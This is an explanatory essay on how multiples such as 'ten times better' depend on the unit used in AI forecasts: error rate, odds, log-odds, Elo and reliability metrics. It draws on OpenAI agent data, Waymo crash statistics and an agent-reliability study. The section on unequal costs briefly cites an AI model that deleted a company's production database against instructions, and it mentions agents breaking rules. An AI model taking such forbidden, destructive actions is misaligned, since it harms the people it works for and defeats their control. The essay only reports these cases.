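# What "N times better" means in AI forecasts: error rate, odds, Elo, compute and time horizon compared

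## What a claim of "N times better" requires

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often express how much a system still has to improve as a multiple. A forecaster might write that an AI must become ten times better before a company can leave it unsupervised, or a hundred times better before it can take over the research that produces new AI systems. Such a multiple always refers to a measured quantity, which may be the share of tasks the system gets wrong, the length of the tasks it can finish, its rating against rivals or the computing power that went into it. These quantities grow at different speeds and have different zero points, so the same improvement can count as 1.1 times better in one and eleven times better in another.

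A forecast of this kind calculates a date from three inputs: the present level of performance, a threshold at which the forecaster expects something to change (such as 99% success), and a rate of improvement, usually taken from past results. If performance grows by a fixed amount each year, the wait in years is the remaining distance divided by that amount. If it grows by a fixed factor, doubling every *d* months, an *N*-fold improvement takes *d* × log₂ *N* months. For example, a system whose performance doubles every six months needs five doublings, or thirty months, to become 32 times better.

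The success rate is the share of task attempts that succeed, and the error rate is the share that fail. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the success rate is 90%, the error rate is 10%, and the odds are 9 to 1. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, odds of 10 to 1 have a log-odds of 1, and odds of 100 to 1 have a log-odds of 2. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an error rate that falls from 10% to 1% has fallen by one order of magnitude. The doubling time is the calendar time a quantity takes to double on its fitted trend. A quantity that climbs steadily from 3 to 12 in a year has a doubling time of six months.

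An invented example shows how much the choice among these matters. A system succeeded at 80% of its tasks a year ago and succeeds at 90% today, and the forecaster sets the threshold at 99%.

| Unit | A year ago | Today | Threshold | Improvement still needed | Trend assumed to continue | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times higher | 10 points a year | 11 months |
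| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 1% | 10 times lower | halves every year | 3 years 4 months |
| Odds | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 times higher | grows 2.25-fold a year | just under 3 years |
| Log-odds (base 10) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.1 times higher | 0.35 a year | just under 3 years |

Here the unit affects every input, and the forecast date varies by more than two years. The straight line in success rates is the least believable of the four, since it reaches 100% after a year and cannot rise further. Odds and log-odds give the same date, because multiplying the odds by a constant factor adds a constant amount to their logarithm. Yet the remaining improvement is elevenfold in odds and about twofold in log-odds, so the same date can correspond to very different multiples. Converting a trend to another unit does not change the date, but changing the assumption about which quantity grows steadily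 does. Two data points are not enough to show which assumption is right.

### What each kind of scale allows

Whether the word "times" means anything depends on the scale. The usual classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and remained divided. Stevens proposed asking instead what kind of scale one has, and answering that by checking which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

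An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks mineral hardness from 1 to 10, but the gaps and ratios between its numbers have no physical meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An ordinal scale can therefore support the claim that one system is better than another, but not a claim about how much better.

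On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. This also holds in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86, again two equal steps. An interval scale therefore supports the claim "it improved by as much again" but not "it is twice as hot". Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the reading, but the same change is a factor of 1.36 in Fahrenheit and about 1.035 in Kelvin, where zero is the lowest possible temperature.

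A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only change that preserves its ratios is a change of unit, as from inches to centimetres. Two metres is twice as long as one metre, whether measured in metres or feet. "N times better" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. Stevens points out that calendar dates form an interval scale, whereas one period of time can properly be called double another.

Growth rates, including doubling times, also need a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius double at each step, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104, which is growth by a factor of 1.36 and then 1.53.

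Under Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if it still works after adding a constant to every value. If it still works after squaring or cubing the values, it is not even an interval scale. The error rate passes as a ratio scale because zero means no errors and 2% is twice 1%. The odds also pass. The log-odds fail because their zero falls at 50% success, which is not an absence of ability, so the "2.1 times" in the table means little.

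### Two steps from a number to what people care about

A number can be on a sound ratio scale and still mislead. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay from August, that a measurement has to pass two steps. The first is from the measurement to the thing measured, such as from marks in a maths test to skill at maths. The second is from the thing measured to what people care about.

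Suppose one pupil answers six questions out of ten correctly and another answers four. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better because her score is 1.5 times as high. To rank the pupils, we need only assume that more skill tends to bring higher marks. Saying how many times better one is also requires marks to be nearly proportional to skill. If marks flatten out near the top, or rise with the square of skill, the order of the pupils stays the same but the ratio of their skill is no longer 1.5.

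Both links hold for sprinting. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and a runner twice as good as Usain Bolt would need about five seconds, a little less than a cheetah. A footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane is much harder to picture. Running speed has a ratio scale, but football ability does not rise in proportion to it, and nobody has a comparable scale for vision or ball control. Using a different measure doesn't solve the problem, because the multiple depends on the measure chosen. Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional, but the greatest players can be orders of magnitude ahead in championships and earnings.

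The second link may also curve in opposite directions for different jobs. Lewis contrasts flying an aircraft, where an autopilot may be useless until it eliminates the last fraction of a per cent of errors, with scientific discovery, where almost any success rate could be transformative. A tenfold cut in the error rate would therefore matter a great deal for an autopilot but fairly little for scientific discovery.

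Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, had made a related argument in February about benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability or just one new skill that 60 similar problems happened to require. She accepts benchmark scores for rough rankings and for tracking milestones, but not as evidence that AI is "halfway" to anything. Even the ranking is unclear if one system solves about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%. Vaintrob has more trust in units such as the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate), whereas Lewis extends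 his objection to time horizons and to indices that combine many benchmarks.

A forecaster can reasonably reply that predicting a date does not require the vertical axis to show true capability, only that the measured quantity keeps to its trend and that the threshold marks the point where something changes. Lewis accepts this method, which the AI evaluator METR uses with time horizons and the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson have used with computing power. But he objects that the forecast's connection to the real world then depends entirely on the threshold, while the trend line gets most of the attention. If the measured quantity doubles every six months, a threshold set four times too low makes the forecast only a year early, because a factor of four is two doublings. But if passing the threshold in that unit would not bring about the change at all, adjusting the date cannot correct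 the forecast.

Treating the trend line as a measure of capability itself is harder to defend. A quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in its entire history before them. This is simple arithmetic when the quantity is measured task length. But if capability itself doubled that fast, the last seven months of updates would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress since the first computers, which Lewis finds implausible. He is relying on intuition, and someone could object that intuitions about exponential growth are poor, but they would also need an independent reason to think capability is proportional to the measure.

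### Temperature also began without a good scale

The best precedent for optimism comes from Lewis, who suggests that AI measurement may now be where thermometry once was. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers marked their thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name). Fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water helped thermometers agree, but only at those points. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could all agree at 0 and 100 yet show 50, 44 and 26 at the same temperature in between.

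Picking the correct liquid was hard because an observer infers temperature from the liquid's height through some law, and testing that law requires already knowing the temperature. AI researchers have the same problem, since they can't plot benchmark scores against true capability to see whether the line is straight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose a standard.

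In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. According to NYU's notes, mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, mercury in two kinds of glass showed 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Claude Pouillet had found in 1837 that air, alcohol and an electrical thermometer stayed proportional to one another across a range of low temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that ideal-gas theory relates a gas's behaviour linearly to absolute temperature, which gives a reason to prefer gas thermometers besides their agreement with each other.

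A similar check is possible for AI. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) bases the difficulty of a test item on how hard it is for a chosen language model, the "reference machine", to describe the item. If the resulting ability scores of other models form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should change only the unit. The two sets of scores should then be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine (an absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees). High correlation would not be enough, because Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly but are not proportional. The paper compares twelve models in this way, but only as a side check on a possibility, so it is more useful as a template than as a result to build on.

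AI may not repeat the success of thermometry. The old thermometer liquids all expanded roughly in step, but AI measures follow curves of different shapes. One may rise in a straight line while another keeps doubling. They also have few fixed reference points like the freezing and boiling points of water. Even a settled scale would leave the second step open. A reader who replied to Lewis's essay pointed out that, for people working with quantum computers, one degree near absolute zero is far harder to deal with than the step from 285 to 284 kelvin.

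Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that nothing in principle prevents consensus on units for cognitive abilities, since units of length and temperature also rest on consensus. They propose grading test items by how few people in the world could answer them, using language models to help extrapolate from the people who took existing tests. Each level up makes success rarer by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, one person in 100 succeeds at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 4. The scale has a meaningful zero, where everyone succeeds, and they treat it as a ratio scale. Level 4 is then twice level 2 when measured in levels, but success at level 4 is a hundred times as rare. Agreeing on a unit would not settle which of these multiples a forecast should use.

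Scholars disagree about whether mental abilities are quantities at all. The psychologist Joel Michell accuses designers of psychological tests of assuming that they are. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that the statistical models behind such tests make the assumption testable, since a model built on it can fail to fit the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a good fit alone does not establish what the test measures, which bears on the first of Lewis's steps.

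### A unit can suit one purpose

The available units can still be useful. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a price index for AI services that adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. It combines many benchmark scores into one capability score per model, on a scale whose zero and unit are both arbitrary. These scores can't support a claim that one model is three times as capable as another. The index still works because it compares prices at equal capability, and adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change that comparison. Errors in the scores do matter, and the paper compares several ways of handling them.

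Lewis similarly advises breaking a broad question into specific ones and arguing each in its own terms. A question about cybersecurity risk can draw on counts of incidents or on insurance premiums. The two steps are then short, and some uses don't need them. A company that spends a fixed sum on repairing each failed task can use the error rate directly, because ten times fewer failures at the same volume of work mean a tenth of the repair bill.

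## Success rates, error rates and odds

The simplest record of an AI system's performance is a count of the tasks it completed and failed, but even with this record, "N times better" depends on whether you compare success rates, error rates or odds. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how AI agents are speeding up the company's own research. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

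Successes doubled in seven months, from 23% to 46%. Failures fell from 77% to 54%, a factor of 1.43. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, rose from 0.30 (23 to 77) to 0.85 (46 to 54), a factor of 2.85. The factor for the odds is always the product of the other two, here 2 × 1.426.

This is why the odds move with successes when success is rare, and with failures when failure is rare.

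| Change in success rate | Successes multiplied by | Failures divided by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 23% to 46% | 2 | 1.43 | 2.85 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1.009 | 10 | 10.1 |

Whether the success rate or the error rate matters more depends on what people do with failures. A mathematician can discard failed proofs if an AI makes many attempts and a computer checks each one. For her, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 10. For an office that has to find and repair each failure, the same improvement only cuts repairs from 99 to 90 per hundred tasks.

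### Four forecasts from one series

To forecast when the agents will reach 95% or 99% success on these tasks, a forecaster can assume that every seven months the success rate will double, gain 23 points, or rise enough to cut failures by a factor of 1.426. She can also assume that the log-odds will keep rising at the same speed. In base 10, the log-odds rose from −0.525 to −0.070, or 0.065 a month, and 95% success corresponds to log-odds of 1.279.

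| Trend assumed to continue | Calculation for 95% | Months to 95% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes double | 7 × log₂(95 ÷ 46) | 7 (May 2027) | 8 (June 2027) |
| Points added steadily | 49 points ÷ 3.29 a month | 15 (January 2028) | 16 (February 2028) |
| Log-odds rise steadily | 1.348 ÷ 0.065 a month | 21 (July 2028) | 32 (June 2029) |
| Failures shrink by a constant factor | 7 × log(54 ÷ 5) ÷ log(1.426) | 47 (September 2030) | 79 (May 2033) |

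The same two numbers put 99% success anywhere from June 2027 to May 2033.

The first two forecasts must fail near 100%, as the straight line did in the earlier invented example. A success rate that doubles every seven months reaches 100% in just under eight months, and one that gains points at a steady rate reaches it in a little over sixteen. Neither trend slows as it approaches the limit, so the doubling forecast takes agents from 95% to 99% in about thirteen days, eliminating four fifths of their remaining failures. Either trend may describe the early growth well, but neither is much use for predicting when an agent will become reliable.

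The error rate has the same problem at the other end. If it had always shrunk at this pace, it would have been 100% about five months before March and above 100% before that. Log-odds have no limit in either direction. Steady growth in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in the success rate, which here would gain nearly four percentage points a month around 50% and less than one point a month at 95%. Statisticians often model success rates this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses such a curve to relate an agent's success to the length of a task, and Elo ratings are log-odds on a different scale. Log-odds are therefore a sensible default for a series that starts low and is expected to end high, though this doesn't show that AI progress follows the curve.

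The log-odds and error-rate forecasts are far apart because the forecaster measured progress between success rates of 23% and 46%, where the odds nearly tripled while the error rate fell by less than a third. Near 100%, the two measures are nearly equivalent. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the error rate a "nine", because it adds a nine to the success rate, as from 99% to 99.9%, and this is also very nearly a tenfold rise in the odds. At the measured speeds, gaining a nine takes 15 months if the forecast extrapolates the odds and 45 months if it extrapolates the error rate. Data from above 90% would bring the two forecasts closer together.

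### What two data points can support

All four curves fit the two data points perfectly, and more points in between wouldn't have helped much to choose among them. Halfway through the seven months, the curves give success rates between 33% and 36%, too close for a noisy measurement to separate. Measurements over the next seven months would be more informative, because by May 2027 the doubling trend gives 92%, the linear trend 69%, the log-odds trend 71% and the shrinking-failures trend 62%. Even then, the linear and log-odds forecasts would be hard to tell apart, though their dates for reaching 99% are sixteen months apart.

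The forecasts are also sensitive to small errors in the data. If the October figure were three points higher or lower, the log-odds forecast for 95% would move from 21 months to 18 or 24, and the error-rate forecast from 47 months to 39 or 57.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are another reason for caution. EconoTimes reports that success on tasks that take humans four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. The odds of success grew 3.6-fold, faster than for the shorter tasks. If both trends in log-odds continued, then after about fourteen months the agents would be more reliable on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That's hard to believe unless researchers give the agents quite different kinds of work at the two lengths, so at least one of the rates probably has to change.

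The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. The mix could have a large effect, because between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. The success rate can also understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems.

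A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as a success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, describes using an AI classifier to judge outcomes and leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the details may have changed, but such exclusions can matter a lot. If a fifth of all outcomes were uncertain, for example, a success rate of 46% among the rest would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. The September post also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Counting assisted successes would therefore give a much higher series, with different multiples and dates.

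The data are still useful because they come from real work, which benchmarks only imitate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses them to argue that extrapolated time horizons overstate what AI does in practice. The data are good evidence that agents completed more of the work researchers gave them, but weak evidence for a forecast date.

### Why long and dangerous work calls for error rates

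If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and steps fail independently, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of finishing the job. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. An increase of 0.9 percentage points in the success rate per step therefore takes the agent from failing most jobs to finishing most of them.

An agent with an error rate *e* per step completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For small *e* this is close to exp(−*en*), which depends only on the product of the error rate and the number of steps. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore complete a job ten times as long with the same overall success rate. With 1% errors, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with 0.1% errors, 693 steps. This gives "ten times better" a concrete meaning for error rates that it lacks for success rates. The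 same relationship is one starting point for estimating a time horizon at 99% success.

Real tasks don't follow this model closely. If a task of four to eight hours were two tasks of two to four hours in a row, OpenAI's agents should have succeeded at 0.46², or 21%, of the longer ones in October. They succeeded at 35%. The same calculation gives 5% for March, when they succeeded at 13%. Perhaps the agents recover from some of their mistakes, or perhaps researchers delegate a long task only when it looks suitable.

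In principle, recovering from errors can make an agent much more reliable. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A developer can therefore raise per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% through better checking, even if the agent makes just as many errors initially.

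Error rates suit safety-critical work because the expected number of accidents is the number of attempts multiplied by the error rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft with ten times that failure rate would still have a success rate of 99.999999% per hour, compared with 99.9999999% at the target, but we would expect ten times as many catastrophic failures over the same number of flight hours.

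### The trials needed to show a nine

High reliability is hard to demonstrate even when a system has it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. So a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

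Showing that an error rate is below 1 in *n* takes about 3*n* trials without a failure, which is 300 trials for 99% success, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7*n* trials in total. Each additional nine therefore requires ten times as many trials, however easily the developers achieved it.

For the aviation target, the rule would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many. Regulators in such fields can't rely on trials alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe how these regulators also model individual failures, including thousands of potential failure modes for nuclear reactors.

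The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the work the system will later do. Three thousand successes on clearly worded requests show little about how an agent will handle a badly worded one.

### The march of nines, on the road

Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on computer vision for self-driving, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that self-driving took so long because improving reliability is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He expected serious software engineering to be similar, because one mistake in production code can leak the personal data of millions of people.

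If Karpathy is right, going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points of success instead of 9. The logarithm of the error rate would fall linearly with total effort. Predicting when a system will reach a given success rate therefore also requires a forecast of effort. A company would gain nines at regular intervals if it put in the same work each year, and faster and faster if it doubled its engineering and computing budgets every year.

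Driverless cars are a natural place to look for nines. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers. The table shows how many crashes, regardless of fault, its cars had for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The figures after 56 million miles come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and those after 96 million from Understanding AI. The rest are company figures, from Waymo at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) at 220 million (to March 2026) and Waymo at just over 270 million (to June 2026).

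| Driverless miles so far | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 15 | – | – |
| 96 million | – | 21 | 20 |
| 170 million | 8 | 17 | 18 |
| 220 million | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 270 million | 5 | 18 | 18 |

Serious crashes fell from 15 to 5 for every 100 by human drivers, an improvement of about half a nine, where one nine is a tenfold reduction. The figures for airbag and injury crashes barely changed while the mileage nearly tripled. At first sight, progress seems to have stalled for all but the most serious crashes.

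However, each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, which hides recent improvement. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 96 million miles, where human drivers would have had 159. The latest release on Waymo's safety pages reports 357 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 78 crashes against 435. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves about 44 crashes in the most recent 175 million miles, against 276 expected for human drivers. If Waymo calculated both comparisons the same way, its crash rate fell from 21% of the human rate to 16%. That gain is modest, and chance could explain it.

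Waymo's record looks better for serious crashes. The company reports 95% fewer, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo describes this as 20 times fewer, but with so few crashes, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to about 90.

Better driving also can't bring these counts to zero, because they include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car. When Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes of a recent period, the one it considered arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Even if Waymo's software made a tenth as many mistakes, the number of airbag crashes might hardly change.

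The crash data record how often the cars crashed but not how much work went into preventing crashes, so they neither confirm nor refute Karpathy's claim. They do show that a driverless system can be far safer than human drivers while its published error rate falls by much less than a factor of ten (one nine) over 175 million miles.

An independent study found a smaller multiple. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo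 about three times better. In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was higher than the human drivers' rate.

The comparisons cover different periods and use different methods, but their results also vary partly because they count different outcomes. Waymo is about three times better at avoiding police-reportable crashes, five or six times better at avoiding injuries and perhaps twenty times better at avoiding serious injuries. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so none of these multiples applies to driving in general.

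The number of nines also depends on what counts as one attempt. Per mile, the human drivers in the insurance study avoided a crash 99.9996% of the time and Waymo 99.9999%. At those rates, a human would avoid a crash over 10,000 miles, roughly a year of driving, 96% of the time, and Waymo 98.7%. A forecaster who says that AI agents need "five nines" has to specify whether that is per action, per task or per year. The ratio of the two crash rates is 3.2 over any distance, which is another advantage of comparing error rates.

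### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether the reliability of AI agents has kept up with their success rates. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service conversations in which the agent can issue refunds or change bookings. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

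Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where it could, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation. It also tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. From the results it calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

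- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost
- robustness, or whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail or wording changes
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also remained sensitive to simple rewording of instructions, though they handled actual tool failures well.

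The consistency metric measures how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, which a success rate leaves out. For each task, the group takes the share of successful runs, *p*, calculates (2*p* − 1)² and averages the result over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can therefore have different scores. An agent that always completes the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent that completes each task in four out of five runs has a consistency of 0.36.

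These two agents have the same error rate but need different remedies. If someone can check the results, the inconsistent agent can retry failed tasks, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. Retrying doesn't help the consistent agent, but its user can learn which tasks to give to a person instead. If nobody checks, the inconsistent agent is more troublesome, since it has only a 33% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row.

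A forecaster can't convert the group's reliability scores into nines. The scores run from 0 to 1, but an overall score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of attempts succeed. The group designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome. A small rise in the overall score can therefore accompany a large fall in the error rate.

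The results of Rabanser and colleagues imply that none of the agents they tested was close to succeeding 99% of the time on these tasks. An agent with a 99% overall success rate must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, because (2 × 0.99 − 1)² is 0.96 and spreading the failures unevenly over the tasks only raises the average. The study found low consistency across all models. The newest ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and later models may do better.

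Benchmarks of this size could not have confirmed a 99% success rate. By the rule of three, a perfect record on 165 independent tasks shows only that the error rate is below about 1.8%, and on 26 tasks that it is below about 11%. Running each task five times gives less evidence than using five times as many tasks, because an agent that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed again. And if 5% of the tasks are impossible as written, no agent can score above 95% without cheating, so the error rate stops falling at 5% however good the agents become.

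### Unequal costs and shared failures

An average error rate counts all failures equally. Suppose an agent fails ten times in every thousand tasks, and nine of the failures cost $10 each while the tenth costs $100,000. Fixing the nine cheap failures raises the success rate from 99% to 99.9%, a tenfold cut in the error rate, but only reduces the expected loss per thousand tasks from $100,090 to $100,000. Fixing only the expensive failure would cut the error rate by a tenth and reduce the expected loss to $90.

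Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because a system can behave safely 99% of the time and still cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. One high-severity violation therefore counts as much as four low-severity ones, which seems far too lenient for some uses. The paper's examples of failures include an AI assistant that deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to, and few companies would accept such a loss to avoid four minor errors such as badly sorted lists. A user who knows what failures cost can use the expected loss per task, which is a ratio scale in money.

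How much a given error rate matters also depends on whether a person reviews the work. As the paper notes, coding assistants became popular despite making many mistakes, because programmers check the output before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

Failures can also be systematic. When thousands of customers use the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. Suppose a thousand companies each give an agent one task a day, and its error rate is 1%. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a problem on any given day, and staff can deal with them. If every copy of the agent fails on the same kind of input, and every company gets that input on the same one day in a hundred, the error rate is still 1%, but all thousand companies have the problem on that day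 and none have it on the other days.

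## Elo ratings and benchmark indices

A success rate depends on the tasks in the test. Researchers can also compare systems by setting them against each other and counting the wins. Chess players have long done this with Elo ratings, and AI researchers have borrowed both the ratings and the mathematics behind them.

### From odds to ratings

The underlying statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each player a positive number called strength. When A plays B, A's odds of winning are A's strength divided by B's. A player with strength 6 therefore has odds of 3 to 1 against a player with strength 2, and wins 75% of their games.

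An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant that the organisers choose. The constant disappears when one rating is subtracted from another, which leaves 400 times the logarithm of the odds. If A and B now stand for the two ratings, A's odds are 10^((A − B)/400). A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

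| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Nobody knows the players' strengths in advance, so organisers adjust the ratings after each game. A common rule adds 20 times the difference between the actual and expected result. A player with a 200-point lead expects 0.76 of a win, so she gains 4.8 points if she wins and loses 15.2 if she loses. When the ratings are right, the gains and losses cancel out over many games.

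Elo is an interval scale, like Celsius, so "twice the Elo" has no meaning. A rating of 2000 is twice a rating of 1000, and 3000 is only 1.5 times 2000, but both pairs are 1,000 points apart, so the higher-rated player has the same odds in each, 316 to 1.

Unlike an Elo rating, strength has a true zero, because a player with no strength always loses. Doubling a player's strength adds 120 points to their rating and doubles their odds against every opponent. Their chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% against a former equal, from 90% to 95% against a weaker opponent, and from 1% to 2% against a far stronger one. "Twice as strong" is therefore a legitimate claim, but only about the odds of winning.

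Elo measures strength on a logarithmic scale, just as log-odds do for odds, so a system that gains a steady 100 points a year doubles its strength about every 14 months.

### Where winning and ability come apart

Ratings suit games because being good at a game largely means winning it. Even in chess, they stop working well near perfect play, where most games are drawn and each draw counts as half a point. If one engine wins 2 games out of 100 against another and draws the rest, it never loses, but its score of 51 to 49 gives it a lead of only 7 rating points.

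Organisers of engine tournaments avoid this by starting games from unbalanced positions and letting each engine play both sides. If the same engine wins 20 games, loses 5 and draws 75 under these conditions, its lead is 53 points. The engines haven't changed, and it isn't obvious which figure better describes the difference between them.

Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. The model uses one number per player to predict the result of every pairing. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C equally often, then A should beat C nine times in ten. But A and C may have styles that make them an even match. In that case no set of ratings fits all three results, and the best fit depends on how often each pair plays. A player's rating can therefore change when new opponents join the pool, even if the player hasn't changed. If two pools never play each other, their ratings have no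 common zero, so a rating in one can't be compared with a rating in the other.

Leaderboards such as LMArena apply the method to chatbots. A user sees two anonymous answers to the same request and votes for one, and the vote counts as a game between the two models. The ratings measure which answers voters prefer, including for their tone and layout, on the requests those voters happen to make. Suppose half of the requests are so easy that voters choose between the answers at random. Even a model that wins every vote on the hard requests gets only 75% of the votes overall, so it cannot lead its opponent by more than 191 points. A large advance in research mathematics might barely raise a model's rating, because few users ask for it.

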